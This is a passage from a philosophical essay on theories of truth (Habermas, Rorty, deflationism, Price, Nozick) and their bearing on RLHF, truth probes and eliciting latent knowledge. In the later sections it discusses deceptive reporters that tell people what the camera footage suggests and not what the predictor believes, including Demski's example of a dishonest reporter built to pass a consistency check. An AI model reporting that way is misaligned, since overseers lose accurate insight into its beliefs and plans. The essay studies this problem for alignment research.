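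In everyday life we mostly take claims to truth and rightness for granted and act on them. When somebody questions one, we can stop, treat it as a hypothesis, and exchange reasons for and against it. Habermas calls this discourse. People can't settle doubts about sincerity by argument. If a son says he cares deeply about his parents but never pays them any attention, we doubt him because of how he acts.

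One of his examples is the assertion that the water in a pot is expanding. The speaker explains this by saying that someone is heating the water, supports the explanation with a law of thermodynamics, and supports the law with repeated observations of how the volume and temperature of bodies change together. A finite number of observations can't logically imply a universal law, but they can give everyone in the discussion a sufficient reason to accept it.

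Habermas then explained truth through such discussions. In 1971 he wrote that the condition for a statement's truth is "the potential assent of all others". In the 1973 essay, he specified that this must be an agreement people could reach whenever and wherever they discuss the claim, under conditions that show the agreement to be justified.

Habermas thought that the rival correspondence theory was circular. Beckermann reconstructed his argument in *Die realistischen Voraussetzungen der Konsenstheorie von J. Habermas* (1972). If a statement is true when it fits reality, we have to explain what "reality" means, and we can only do so by making further statements that we take to be true. But this only shows that we need statements to describe where the diamond is, not that its location depends on them. Habermas later drew this distinction himself.

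### The ideal speech situation

A consensus theory needs a way to tell justified agreement from agreement reached through pressure or ignorance. Habermas saw that a second agreement couldn't settle whether the first was justified, because we would then have to ask whether the second was justified, and so on without end. He therefore looked for conditions on the discussion itself. A discussion that meets them is an ideal speech situation, in which only what he called the "unforced force" of the better argument persuades people.

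The University of Groningen's *Habermas’ consensus theory of truth* lists two of the early conditions: all potential participants have an equal chance to take part, and all have an equal chance to offer interpretations and justifications. Habermas later named four conditions as the most important:

1. Everyone who could make a relevant contribution can take part.
2. All participants have an equal voice.
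3. Participants are free to say what they honestly think, without deceiving others or themselves.
4. There is no coercion in the process or its rules.

Real discussions rarely meet all four conditions, and nobody can certify that one has. For this reason, in a published interview by Habermas, Demmerling and Krüger, Habermas calls the name "ideal speech situation" misleading, because it makes the conditions sound like something that might exist. He came to see them as assumptions that people can't avoid making when they argue seriously. We may treat a result as reasonable as long as we look for exclusion, suppressed arguments, manipulation and self-deception and find no obvious cases.

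None of the four conditions gives the participants new evidence. Discussion can pool what people already know, which would help if one viewer of the vault's footage had noticed a flicker that the others missed. But if the tampering is perfect, viewers who meet all four conditions still can't find out that the diamond is gone. Habermas could reply that participants may ask for an inspection, but then the inspection would reveal the theft, not the discussion.

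### What makes an argument better?

If many people who have tested goldfish agree about their memory, their agreement is good evidence because the goldfish's behavior influenced their conclusions. But agreement can be evidence of truth without being what truth consists in, just as smoke is evidence of fire without being fire. According to this objection, Habermas described how people justify claims and mistook that for an account of what makes claims true.

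Beckermann goes further and argues that the theory depends on the realism it was meant to replace. Habermas writes that everyone else would have to be able to convince themselves that the speaker is describing the object correctly. Beckermann asks what they would be convincing themselves of. If agreement makes a statement true, they can't first check whether it is true and then agree for that reason. Arguments make sense as a way of showing that something is so. But if the final agreement determines what is so, it doesn't matter how people reach it, and arguments have no function.

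Beckermann finds the same problem in what Habermas says about experts. Habermas held that when a few people agree, we can expect others to join them if we have no reason to doubt the few people's competence. Normally, a competent goldfish researcher is one who can find out what goldfish remember. Beckermann argues that in a consistent consensus theory, competence could only be the ability to foresee what everyone will finally agree on, and it is hard to see how anyone could have it.

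Habermas also claimed that observation can compel agreement because we can trace scientific observations back to measurements of length, time and mass. Beckermann replies that we can measure temperature by the length of a column of mercury only because that length in fact varies with temperature, which no rule of discussion can guarantee.

Beckermann was writing about the 1971 texts. The 1973 essay contains a partial answer, since an agreement counts only if good arguments produced it, and the example of the heated water shows what a good argument looks like. But we still need to know what makes one argument better than another. If a better argument is one more likely to lead people to the truth, the theory uses truth to explain truth. If it is one that would persuade more people under ideal conditions, we have no independent reason to think those people would be right.

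Another problem is that new arguments can overturn any agreement. If an ideal agreement could still be mistaken, then truth is something other than ideal agreement. One could define conditions so perfect that they rule out mistakes, but the American philosopher Donald Davidson suspected that such conditions would have little to do with human abilities. Putnam's ideal conditions faced a similar difficulty.

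### What Habermas gave up and what he kept

Habermas soon saw the difficulties and never allowed "Wahrheitstheorien" to appear in English. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that his early statements are somewhat unclear, and that only on one reading did he define factual truth by ideal consensus.) In *Truth and Justification*, published in German in 1999, he held that the objective world makes statements true, and that a true statement refers accurately to existing objects or represents how things are. He also held that truth "transcends justification" (a phrase Ueda quotes), meaning that the best justification available at a given time and place can turn out to be wrong.

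He still rejected the idea that philosophers can compare statements with a world already divided into statement-like facts. The world consists of objects and events, which people can describe only in some language. His argument for realism starts from action. A guard who believes that the vault is locked goes home without questioning it. If he returns to find the door open, he has to reconsider, and he and his colleagues may argue about what happened. Once they have settled the question, they act on the answer. People who act together have to assume that they share a single world in which their plans can fail.

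People thus still test disputed claims through discussion, and Ueda emphasizes this continuity. On his reading, a speaker may properly call "Elephants have long noses" true only if they have a justification for saying so, such as an encyclopedia or a documentary. This is a rule about when people may use the word "true", and it is compatible with the later view that a justified statement can still be false.

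Habermas continued to define moral rightness in terms of idealized agreement. On this definition, a moral norm is valid if and only if everyone affected could accept, without coercion, the foreseeable effects of everyone following it on each person's interests and values. For example, if guards, visitors and everyone else affected could freely accept the consequences of a rule that lets guards search visitors' bags, their agreement makes the rule valid. But if the diamond is gone from the vault, their free agreement that it is still there would not make that true.

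Habermas also insists that people actually hold these discussions, because one person imagining what others would accept can easily get it wrong. This isn't always possible, since a patient in a coma, for instance, can't discuss their own treatment. His theory implies that people can only partly justify many moral rules, using arguments that don't convince everyone but that nobody they consider reasonable has defeated.

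### Rorty: justification to audiences

The American pragmatist Richard Rorty thought Habermas should have given up more. He held that people justify beliefs to particular audiences, and that there is no further goal called truth that they could aim at or recognize when they reached it. We still use the word "true" to endorse what someone has said, and also as a caution. Someone who says a belief is "justified, but perhaps not true" is warning that a better audience might raise objections nobody has thought of yet.

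Rorty's account fits the case of the aether well. A cautious physicist in 1882 could have said that the evidence supported the aether but that it might not exist. Rorty takes such a remark as a reminder that later physicists might not find the evidence convincing, and they did not. On his view, saying that a truth direction tracks more than current opinion means that its scores would satisfy some better audience than the present one.

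Habermas objects that truth doesn't vary with time and place the way justification does. The aether didn't stop existing when physicists stopped believing in it. Rorty could accept that sentence and answer that it only expresses our own well-justified view of the aether. He could also ask what anyone would do differently if they aimed at truth as well as at justifying their beliefs to more and better audiences.

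The burnt vault makes this answer less convincing. If the fire has destroyed all the evidence of the theft, no better audience will ever correct the people who trust the footage, but it is still appropriate to warn them that their belief might be false. Rorty could appeal to an audience that might have looked inside before the fire. But that audience is better because it would have seen whether the diamond was there, so it is hard to explain the warning without mentioning the diamond. Price answers differently, arguing that without truth as a further standard, speakers would merely be exchanging opinions.

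### Do paid raters meet the conditions?

Developers of language models use human agreement of a much more ordinary kind. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare several responses to the same prompt and rank them. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these preferences, and then adjust the language model so that it produces responses with high predicted rewards. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, give the quantity that the reward model's training minimizes. For a single comparison it is

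*L* = −ln σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)),

where *x* is the prompt, *y*₁ the response that the rater preferred, *y*₂ the one they rejected, *r* the reward, and σ the same function that turns a linear probe's sum into a value between 0 and 1. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher, *L* is about 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, *L* is about 2.13, so training pushes its reward up. The formula contains no place for the rater's reasons. A rater who prefers "Goldfish forget things within seconds" because they have always heard it affects the reward in exactly the same way as one who rejects it after reading the research.

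One example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI derived from GPT-3 and released in 2022. *Truth machines* (Munn, Magee and Arora, 2023) describes how OpenAI trained it in enough detail to check Habermas's four conditions.

OpenAI's process clearly fails the **inclusion** condition. It used 40 English-speaking raters, and the prompts came from early users, who had to know about the model, join a waiting list and, for extensive use, pay by credit card. People who knew more about a topic than the raters could not contribute, and neither could most of the people the answers might affect.

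**Equal voice.** The formula gives every comparison the same weight, whoever made it, so the raters have something like equal votes. But they don't have a voice in Habermas's sense, because choosing a response doesn't let them question another rater's choice or try to change it by argument. They also didn't write their instructions, in which OpenAI told them to look for helpful, truthful and harmless responses.

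**Honesty.** Raters may well choose the response they sincerely think best, but the ratings don't show whether they do. Munn and colleagues cite the worry that tired or bored annotators take shortcuts. They also describe workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a different platform, who face unclear instructions and whose clients may reject work they consider wrong. Under such rules, guessing the expected answer is safer than giving one's own.

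**Freedom from coercion.** Raters need the work, and the company that pays them decides what good work is. Journalists found that OpenAI had used low-paid Kenyan workers to label toxic text, and Munn and colleagues infer that it very likely used the same arrangement for InstructGPT. Better pay would remove some of the pressure, but the arrangement would still be what Habermas calls strategic action, in which people cooperate for what they get out of it and need not find the goal reasonable.

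Paid raters therefore come closest to equality, and only in how the formula counts their choices. They don't fully meet any of the conditions.

The training procedure also handles disagreement differently from a discussion. Raters disagreed significantly, according to OpenAI's account of InstructGPT. If six out of ten raters prefer response A to response B, the average of *L* is lowest when A's reward is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher than B's. Training for higher reward then pushes the language model towards producing A. In a discussion, the other four would ask the six to explain themselves, and might turn out to be right. Developers could let raters argue before they choose, and some researchers train models towards a better judge in other ways, but ordinary ratings summarise the opinions raters actually hold.

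### Several notions of truth in one training process

Munn and colleagues argue that InstructGPT combines several classical theories of truth. They link its initial training on internet text to consensus, because the model tends to repeat whatever people write most often. They link confident prediction to coherence. When they gave InstructGPT the premises that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man, it completed the conclusion with "mortal" at a probability of 99.12%. They see pragmatism in the instruction to be helpful, and correspondence in the raters' knowledge that objects fall downward and that unicorns don't exist. They conclude that developers adjust these notions to suit their product.

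Munn and colleagues also tested how models continue "Two plus two equals", with 100 queries per model. Larger models got it wrong more often, in up to a quarter of cases. Munn and colleagues trace this to George Orwell's novel *1984*, in which the ruling party can make people believe that the answer is five. Human feedback removed the error in all but one of the models.

This experiment counts against the link they draw between frequent text and consensus. People write "two plus two equals five" because they are quoting Orwell, and hardly any of them believe it. A sentence's frequency therefore doesn't measure actual consensus, let alone agreement among people who have weighed the arguments. High probability isn't coherence in the philosophical sense either, since "five" is the most coherent continuation in a discussion of the novel but contradicts the rest of arithmetic.

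The more general problem is that Munn and colleagues describe what causes a model to produce a statement, whereas theories of truth concern what makes the statement true. They write that language models can't use the correspondence theory because they can't look at the world outside their data. But someone who has spent their life in a library can have true beliefs about Namibia. Correspondence requires that Namibia be as they believe it to be, not that they go there and check. Munn and colleagues give the example of a model trained only on European texts from before 1500, which would place the Earth at the center of the universe. This is a convincing example of how data limit a model because the Earth's position in those texts was already wrong when they were written.

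Their account of the training is still useful for interpreting probes. If raters reward responses for being helpful or inoffensive as well as accurate, training may strengthen an activation pattern that mixes these qualities. A probe trained on simple facts could pick up the mixture, because "Paris is in France" is accurate, helpful and inoffensive.

### Language models and inferentialism

Arai and Tsugawa go further than Munn and colleagues and propose a consensus theory of truth specifically for language models. They start from inferentialism, the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that a sentence gets its meaning from its role in reasoning. Understanding "This is an apple" includes knowing that it implies "This is a fruit", and that if the apple is green all over, it isn't red all over. People make the first inference without adding the premise that all apples are fruit. Arai and Tsugawa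 argue that language models also learn such inferences from patterns of use, since nobody programs logical rules into them.

They then argue that text-only models have contact with the world only through the training text, feedback and conversation that people give them. If someone replaced every "Apples are red" in the training data with "Apples are rainbow-colored", the model would probably come to believe it. Because people can alter all these inputs at will, Arai and Tsugawa think correspondence is the wrong theory of truth for such models. They hold that human feedback sets a norm for what a model ought to say, and that truth arises in this interaction between people and the model.

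The comparison with inferentialism is plausible as an account of how models learn to use words, although Arai and Tsugawa acknowledge that Brandom's theory deals with separate propositions while models compute with continuous vectors. The argument about truth is much weaker. If parents taught a child that apples are rainbow-colored, we would say they had deceived the child. The same is true of a model trained on false text, because its beliefs depend on that text. If agreement between the model and its trainers made the sentence true, nobody could deceive a model in this way.

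Another problem is that OpenAI asked the raters to prefer truthful responses. If "true" meant "what raters prefer", it would have been asking them to prefer what they prefer. To follow the instruction, a rater has to consider what color apples are. Brandom himself distinguishes what people do from what they ought to do, and a record of preferences contains only what they did. Arai and Tsugawa reply that people inside a practice treat as a norm what looks from outside like a mere regularity. But these raters treat the facts about apples as the standard for their choices.

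Habermas's early theory wouldn't support the proposal either, since paid raters don't meet his conditions. Arai and Tsugawa cite him as a consensus theorist, but they also appeal to a criticism of Brandom that he published in English in 2003. By then he held that the objective world makes factual statements true. Arai and Tsugawa also extend their account to systems in which language models rate each other's responses and no human takes part. If such models all agreed that apples were rainbow-colored, anyone could show that they were wrong by looking at an apple.

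### Moral and factual statements on one truth direction

Researchers could train a probe on both factual statements, such as "Goldfish forget things within seconds", and moral ones, such as "It is wrong to enslave people". If the later Habermas is right, "true" and "false" mean different things for the two kinds. On his view, the goldfish statement is false because goldfish remember things for longer than that, while the slavery statement is right because the people slavery affects could not all freely accept it. A single direction might therefore separate the labels on both kinds of statement without measuring one underlying property.

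Such a direction could track what most people in the training data endorse, since they agree both that Paris is in France and that slavery is wrong. It could also track whether a claim would survive objections, which Habermas expects of correct factual and moral claims alike. Good performance on the mixed set wouldn't distinguish between these possibilities. Researchers would need separate results for factual and moral statements, and each group would have to include statements on which popular opinion is mistaken.

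They would also have to correct the two kinds of labels differently. They can check the goldfish claim against an experiment. If they took moral labels from the free citizens of ancient Rome, many of whom accepted slavery, no measurement would reveal the error. On Habermas's view, they would have to ask whether the enslaved could accept the practice too. Someone who thinks moral facts exist independently of any agreement would reject this contrast, and so would a deflationist who applies the equivalence schema to both kinds of statement.

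Defining moral rightness by agreement only gives an answer if people would agree. Habermas doesn't expect them to agree on every question about values. Whether someone should become a doctor depends on their background, talents and wishes, and people with different lives need not find the same reasons convincing for their own choices. Habermas calls such questions ethical and expects universal agreement only on moral questions, which concern what we owe to everyone. Critics such as Thomas McCarthy point out that real disputes often don't fit this division, and that people may disagree about whether a question is moral or ethical.

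Beckermann noticed in 1972 that Habermas hadn't considered the possibility that participants in a discussion might never agree. The later Habermas can explain why they should tend to agree on factual questions, because they are all dealing with the same world and any of them can be proved wrong by it. He has no equivalent explanation for values. People who make a moral claim may intend it to hold for everyone, but that doesn't ensure that everyone who listens carefully and reasons well will accept it. The four conditions remove exclusion, dishonesty and pressure, but two people whose discussion meets those conditions can still give different weight to liberty and security.

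Raters may disagree about a statement such as "Eating meat is wrong" because some are tired, some know little about animals, or some care about different things. Rest and better information would help with the first two. If the raters would remain divided even after a free discussion with all the relevant facts, there is no idealized consensus for a probe to track. A reward model trained on their choices would still give one answer a higher reward than the other unless the raters split exactly evenly.

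## Argument: deflationary truth, and whether eliciting latent knowledge needs correspondence

Peirce and the early Habermas both tried to explain what truth consists in, but deflationists think truth has no nature to explain. If deflationists are right, the difference between a direct translator and a human simulator can't depend on the nature of truth, and eliciting latent knowledge doesn't require the correspondence theory. But they still have to say how the two reporters differ.

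### "True" as a device for generalizing

Frank Ramsey argued in 1927 that "It is true that Caesar was murdered" means no more than "Caesar was murdered". The German logician Gottlob Frege had said in 1918 that "It is true that I smell the scent of violets" has the same content as "I smell the scent of violets" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth*, 1997).

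The American logician W. V. O. Quine described how this works for sentences. When we put "Snow is white" in quotation marks, we are naming the sentence and talking about words. When we add "is true", we cancel the quotation marks and are talking about snow again. Quine therefore called the word "true" a device for disquotation. He commented that, for all our talk of sentences, "our eye is on the world" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Deflationary Theory of Truth*). *Quine’s conflicts with truth deflationism* (Tauriainen, 2022) explains that philosophers disagree about whether this made him a deflationist.

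Paul Horwich and Hartry Field are the best-known recent defenders of deflationism. In *Truth* (1998), Horwich applies the equivalence schema to propositions, which are what sentences express. Field applies it to sentences, and only to those the speaker understands. Both have to leave out some instances of the schema, because a sentence such as "This sentence is not true" leads to a contradiction.

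If calling a sentence true only repeats it, the word "true" may seem unnecessary, but most deflationists think we have the concept of truth because we need it to generalize. Suppose that engineers trust a reporter completely but don't know what it will output tomorrow. They want to say that if it outputs that the diamond is in the vault, then the diamond is in the vault, and so on for every possible output. English has no pronoun that stands for a whole sentence, so they can't easily say "For all *p*, if the reporter outputs that *p*, then *p*." With the word "true", they can say "Everything it outputs tomorrow will be true."

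Deflationists can also say that there are truths people will never find out. Field treats this as shorthand for an endless "or" statement: either the number of Caesar's birds was even and we will never have reason to believe it, or it was odd and we will never have reason to believe it, and so on through every other statement. By ordinary logic, the number was either even or not even, so by the schema, either "The number was even" or "The number was not even" is true. This is the answer most people expect about lost facts, and the reasoning doesn't mention inquirers.

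### Applying the schema to the two reporters

The schema already distinguishes the reporters' answers when a thief has taken the diamond and left a photograph over the lens:

1. "The diamond is in the vault" is true if and only if the diamond is in the vault.
2. The thief has taken the diamond, so it is not in the vault.
3. The human simulator's answer, "The diamond is in the vault", is therefore not true.
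4. "The diamond is not in the vault" is true if and only if the diamond is not in the vault.
5. The direct translator's answer, "The diamond is not in the vault", is therefore true.
6. "People who watch the footage would say that the diamond is in the vault" is true if and only if people who watch the footage would say that the diamond is in the vault.
7. They would say so, and the statement about them is therefore true.

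The condition in line 1 mentions a diamond and a vault, while the condition in line 6 also mentions people and footage. The human simulator answers as though someone had asked about the people.

We get a different result if we define truth by agreement. Suppose that "The diamond is in the vault" is true if and only if people would agree on it after unlimited discussion of the footage. Together with line 1, this implies that the diamond is in the vault if and only if people would agree that it is. So even if the diamond had been stolen, it would be in the vault as long as a good enough photograph of it was taped over the lens. Defenders of the definition can avoid this by letting the people enter the vault, but deflationists don't have to specify ideal conditions for inquiry at all.

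Line 2, however, is an assumption about a diamond, not a consequence of the schema. Someone who thought a diamond was wherever people agreed it was could accept every instance of the schema and still reject line 2. Hardly anyone thinks this about diamonds, but the later Habermas thinks moral rightness depends on what people could agree to. He can still accept that "Slavery is wrong" is true if and only if slavery is wrong, because the schema is neutral about which facts depend on human verdicts.

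Deflationists can also state what engineers might want from a reporter. A reporter is truthful if, for every *p*, it outputs that *p* only if *p*. It is honest about the predictor if it outputs that *p* only if the predictor represents that *p*. It simulates people if it outputs that *p* whenever they would say that *p*. None of these conditions requires a theory of what truth consists in. But the honesty condition depends on what it means for the predictor to represent that *p*, which the schema doesn't explain.

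### How can truth have a direction if it has no nature?

Deflationism may also seem hard to reconcile with the existence of truth directions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry points out that Venezuela's political history explains why Caracas is its capital, while the physics of the solar system explains why the earth revolves around the sun. Both statements are true, but their explanations have nothing in common. Two mammals, by contrast, are both mammals because of a shared ancestry. On one version of deflationism, true statements are more like games, since chess and catch are both games but have no common explanation for being games.

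A truth direction doesn't refute deflationism. Even if true statements have no underlying nature in common, a single list of weights can separate them from false ones because the network processes them in a similar way. A probe gets its input from activations, and has no contact with Caracas or the sun. Both statements could produce the same kind of activation because the model has learned to treat both as reliable. In the small network that Ravfogel and colleagues trained, the separation arose because true sentences appeared alongside other true sentences.

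A correspondence theorist should say much the same, because the network can't inspect the relation between a sentence and Venezuela either. On both views, a direction that separates true from false statements about cities and planets might represent "what the model accepts" or "what people usually assert". So finding one direction that works across many topics doesn't show that the direction tracks a property of the outside world that all true statements share.

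### Before disquotation comes translation

Field's version of deflationism makes the problem about meaning especially clear. In what he calls the pure disquotational sense, calling a sentence true is just asserting it. Someone who knows no Polish can't assert "Śnieg jest biały", so they don't understand "'Śnieg jest biały' is true" either, even though "is true" is English. Field therefore adds an extended sense, in which a foreign sentence is true if a correct translation of it into a language we understand is true in the pure sense. "Śnieg jest biały" means that snow is white, so it is true in the extended sense if and only if snow is white.

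A list of 4,096 activations is even harder to read than a Polish sentence. To call the list true, we have to translate it into a sentence like "The diamond is gone", and the schema doesn't determine whether the translation is correct. One engineer might translate the predictor's state as "The diamond is gone" and another as "The diamond is in the vault", and both could apply the schema to their own English sentence without a logical error. Mathematical logic even provides easy ways to interpret symbols so that a chosen set of sentences comes out true.

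The pure sense also has a strange consequence, which Richard Kimberly Heck discusses in *Against Disquotation*. Calling "Snow is white" true in this sense is just calling snow white, whatever English speakers use the words to mean. If they had used "white" for the color of coal, "Snow is white" would still have been true in this sense, because snow would still have been white. Field accepts this. It would be a serious defect for activations, because further training can change what a network does with the same list of numbers, and engineers need a translation that would change accordingly.

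Deflationists who start from propositions avoid this consequence. They can say that a sentence is true if it expresses a true proposition. If people used the sentence differently, it would express a different proposition. But then we have to ask what makes a sentence, or a list of activations, express one proposition and not another.

Field can follow Quine in judging translations by practical standards, such as how well they let people communicate. Several translations may then be equally good. This is often harmless, but in the vault example it matters what the translation is for. A dictionary that turns the predictor into a human simulator works very well if people want answers that fit what they can already see, but it fails if they want to know what they would find on opening the door.

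Heck argues in *Disquotation, Translation, and Context-Dependence* that practical standards for translation don't let us avoid substantive questions about meaning. Suppose Maria, in a crowded restaurant, gestures towards the bar and says "That woman is a great musician." To translate her remark, I have to use the words "that woman" and indicate the right person. If Maria was talking about the pianist Yoko Miwa, indicating the singer Diana Krall would be a mistranslation. Some relation between Maria and Miwa must therefore determine which translation is correct. If we can describe that relation without mentioning translation, we have a substantive account of what Maria's words refer to, which disquotation was supposed to make unnecessary.

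The same problem arises for a predictor. Suppose a company runs two identical vaults, each with its own diamond and copy of the predictor, and thieves rob both in exactly the same way. The copies have the same activations, but one represents that the north vault's diamond is gone and the other that the south vault's diamond is gone. To translate them correctly, we need to know which cameras supply which copy. The cable from a camera to a computer is a physical connection, which we can describe without translating anything. A deflationist can reply that the cable helps settle what the activations are about, but that it doesn't follow that truth consists in such a connection.

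### Comparing beliefs with other beliefs

Abram Demski's *ELK Thought Dump* (2022) applies a similar objection to eliciting latent knowledge. Demski, an AI alignment researcher, says he is interested in truth only as a way of understanding meaning. On his view, the schema identifies "true" as a name for the correspondence between beliefs and the world but doesn't specify what that correspondence is, so it doesn't help when we are unsure what a belief is about.

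Philosophers sometimes imagine a radical interpreter in such cases, who knows all the facts that could determine what a language means but doesn't yet understand the language. This interpreter could look at the diamond, the thief and the predictor's activations and search for a match. Demski thinks this idea assumes too much. The interpreter would have to see reality without describing it in any language, and to make this precise we would have to decide beforehand what reality is made of. He prefers to imagine an ordinary agent, Alice, who judges the beliefs of another, Bob. Alice can't compare Bob's beliefs with reality directly, so she compares them with her own.

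The forum post *Why I Reject the Correspondence Theory of Truth* draws a more radical conclusion from the same observation. We notice that a drawing has a scar on the wrong side of someone's face by comparing the drawing with what we see. But what we see is a model our brain has built, and psychologists who study perception compare that model with the readings of instruments, which depend on further models. The post argues that if we only ever compare models with other models, truth can't be a relation between a model and the world.

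A good reply from one reader is that a definition of truth can be correct even if it doesn't give us a way to check what is true. The diamond's owner may be unable to enter the vault, but whether her belief is true still depends on where the diamond is.

Alice also has to put Bob's beliefs into terms that she can compare with hers. If Bob sits opposite her, he can think that the door is on the left while she thinks it is on the right, without the two of them disagreeing. They can both say that it is to the west. Demski calls a language that transfers easily between agents in this way a third-person perspective. Once Alice has translated both sets of beliefs into it, Bob's belief corresponds to hers if the two are the same. The reporter is meant to translate the predictor's private descriptions of its observations into the language that people share.

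Equality after translation shows whether two agents agree, but they may agree on a mistake. If the photograph had fooled the predictor as well as the viewers, their beliefs would match and the diamond would still be gone. If it fooled only the viewers, they would compare the predictor's belief with their own and judge the predictor wrong. One of Demski's readers objected that his account covers only agreement between Alice and Bob, and Demski writes that objective truth, independent of any particular agent, still needs explaining. A deflationist would add only that the shared sentence "The diamond is gone" is true if and only if the diamond is gone, which leaves the harder task of producing the translation.

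Demski considers looking for correspondence in patterns of cause and effect. In a computer simulation of a hurricane, changing the air pressure at one point affects the other values much as it would in the real storm. We could therefore search the predictor for computations whose causes and effects match those in a person's model of the same events. But this fails when a system reasons from effects to causes. When a detective infers a burglary from an empty pedestal, her thought of the pedestal causes her thought of the burglary, whereas the burglary itself caused the pedestal to be empty.

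Another of his proposals tests the reporter on imagined changes. The reporter must edit the predictor so that it reasons as if, say, the vault's lights had failed, and then answer further questions by examining the edited predictor. People check whether its answers remain plausible. An ordinary human simulator would fail because it ignores most of the predictor. But Demski describes a dishonest reporter that would pass. It records the lights' failure in one part of the predictor, reads that record when asked the next question, and answers as a person who knew about the lights would. This reporter looks in the same place for every question, which might make it detectable.

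### Nozick's tracking conditions

If the nature of correspondence is too hard to pin down, engineers might ask for something more testable. Demski suggests the conditions that the American philosopher Robert Nozick proposed for knowledge. A person S knows that *p* if and only if

1. *p* is true;
2. S believes that *p*;
3. if *p* were not true, S would not believe that *p*;
4. if *p* were true, S would believe that *p*.

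Nozick's "would" concerns what happens when we imagine changing the facts. Demski thinks that this gives the wrong result for a predictor. Suppose that it sees someone push over the first domino in a long row and correctly concludes that the last one will fall. If somebody intervened to hold up only the last domino, the predictor, which has no information about this, would still expect it to fall. By condition 3 it would not have known that the domino would fall, even in the normal case. Demski therefore interprets the conditions as probabilities. A reporter tracks *p* well if

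*P*(the reporter says *p* | *p*) is close to 1, and *P*(the reporter says *p* | not *p*) is close to 0,

where the vertical line means "given that".

These conditions depend heavily on which situations we count. In an example with 1,010 nights, the diamond stays in the vault on 900, a thief takes it in full view of the camera on 100, and a thief takes it and covers the lens with a photograph on 10. A human simulator's answer is "gone" on 100 of the 110 nights when the diamond is gone, or about 91%, and on none of the other 900. It appears to track the diamond well across all the nights, but the probability that it answers "gone" when the thief has used a photograph is zero. Demski warns that a correlation may hold in training and fail once the system is in use.

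A deflationist can state the tracking conditions for a particular claim without the word "true": if the diamond were in the vault, the reporter would answer that it was, and if it weren't, the reporter would not. Whether tracking is a form of correspondence depends on how much we want it to explain. Demski also considers using it as a theory of meaning, on which an internal state means *p* to the extent that it tracks whether *p*. Tracking would then be a substantive relation between activations and the world, and it would tell us how to translate the model's internal states.

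Demski acknowledges that it wouldn't give very specific translations. A state that tracks whether the diamond is gone also tracks whether the pedestal is empty and whether the owner has lost a fortune. The problem is worse for false beliefs. A predictor trained only on texts written before 1882 can't track whether the aether exists, because it never does, but some of the predictor's states may track whether physicists write about the aether. We would normally say that the predictor has a mistaken belief about the aether, not a correct belief about physicists. *Why I Reject the Correspondence Theory of Truth* raises the same difficulty for causal theories with the example of Ptolemy, whose beliefs about the sun's motion depended causally on the sun but were inaccurate.

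Tracking is more useful for deciding between two candidate translations. If a state in a language model tracks how long goldfish remember things even when popular opinion is wrong, that supports translating it as a belief about goldfish. If it tracks popular opinion instead, "people say so" is the better translation. Experimenters can look for this difference wherever they know the facts.

### Should the reporter convey truths or the predictor's beliefs?

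Some people who work on eliciting latent knowledge argue that a reporter should tell us what the predictor believes, rather than what is true. A reporter that always gave the true answer would have to correct the predictor's mistakes, which means doing science as well as translation. It would also hide those mistakes. If the predictor wrongly believed that the diamond was safe, such a reporter would answer that the diamond was gone, and people would learn nothing about what the predictor believed.

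This matters because people want to know what an AI system is trying to do. One system might lose the diamond through a plan it expected to keep the diamond safe. Another might choose a plan it expected to lose the diamond while the camera still showed it. If both systems reported their beliefs honestly, people could tell them apart before either plan was carried out. Correspondence would also matter less, because the reporter's answer only has to match the predictor's representation to be honest, wherever the diamond is. The problem would then be more accurately called eliciting latent belief, since nobody can know something false.

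But the owner also wants to keep her diamond, and an honest reporter passes on the predictor's errors. Training corrects the predictor only when it gets the footage wrong, so it could have false beliefs about anything that never affects the picture. Searching for a good plan can make this worse. If the system compares thousands of plans and picks one for which the reporter says the diamond will be safe, it may well pick a plan whose safety the predictor overestimates. The reporter can't warn anyone about a danger that the predictor doesn't represent. People would still have to check the predictor's beliefs against what happens in the vault.

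An honest answer can also omit something that people have no word for. Until the 1860s, people called two minerals "jade" without knowing that they were different. Suppose a predictor at that time could distinguish them and foresaw that a thief would replace a piece of one with a piece of the other. If the owner asked whether her vault would still contain jade, an honest reporter would have to answer yes. It could add that the answer left out a distinction she might care about, but it would have to teach her the distinction before she could understand what she would lose.

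### Price's third norm

Price's thought experiment about speakers who merely compare notes is also an argument against deflationism. These speakers follow norms of sincerity and justification. In "Truth as Convenient Friction" (2003), Price adds a third norm: it is incorrect to assert that *p* if not *p*, even if you are sincere and have excellent grounds.

They could still have a word that satisfies the equivalence schema. One speaker could say "That's true" to express the same opinion as another, or "Everything she says is true" to endorse many opinions at once. But the word would give them no reason to settle their disagreements. Price concludes that the schema and the ability to generalize leave out an essential part of the function of truth.

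Deflationists can point out that the third norm doesn't need the word "true". It is incorrect to assert that goldfish forget things within seconds if they don't, and incorrect to assert that the diamond is in the vault if it isn't. "It is incorrect to assert what isn't true" just generalizes over such cases. Field treats talk of a norm of asserting the truth as this kind of generalization. His account explains how we state the norm, but Price can still ask why people need to follow it.

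Lionel Shapiro offers one answer in *Truth's dialectical role* (2024). He agrees that truth has a role in dialogue, but explains that role by the authority speakers claim when they assert something, which others acknowledge or refuse to acknowledge. He argues that Price's conclusion against deflationism doesn't follow. Rorty rejects the norm itself, though he agrees, as Knowles (2026) notes, that truth can't be reduced to justification or usefulness.

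The norm makes a practical difference to people who receive conflicting answers from two reporters. The human simulator's answer is well justified by the footage, and the direct translator's is well justified by the predictor's calculations. People who cared only about justification relative to each body of evidence could accept both. If they think that at least one answer must be wrong, they have a reason to open the vault. Eliciting latent knowledge therefore needs Price's third norm. It doesn't follow that it needs the correspondence theory, because the norm only requires people to judge an assertion that *p* by whether *p*. Price himself explains the norm by what it does for speakers who take it seriously, not by correspondence.

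### Why acting on true reports works

Another argument for correspondence is that it explains why acting on true reports usually succeeds. Suppose a reporter says the thief will leave by the north door, and the guards wait there and catch him. People who act on true reports usually do better than people who act on false ones. Correspondence theorists compare this to using a map, which helps travelers because its lines match the streets. If "true" were only a device for generalizing, it would be hard to see how truth could explain anything. Field argued for a correspondence view before he became a deflationist, and *Truth, Disquotation, and Deflationism* attributes to him the claim that we need a concept of truth that reduces to physical relations to explain why organisms' behavior succeeds.

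Deflationists explain each success separately:

1. The guards want to catch the thief and believe that he will leave by the north door.
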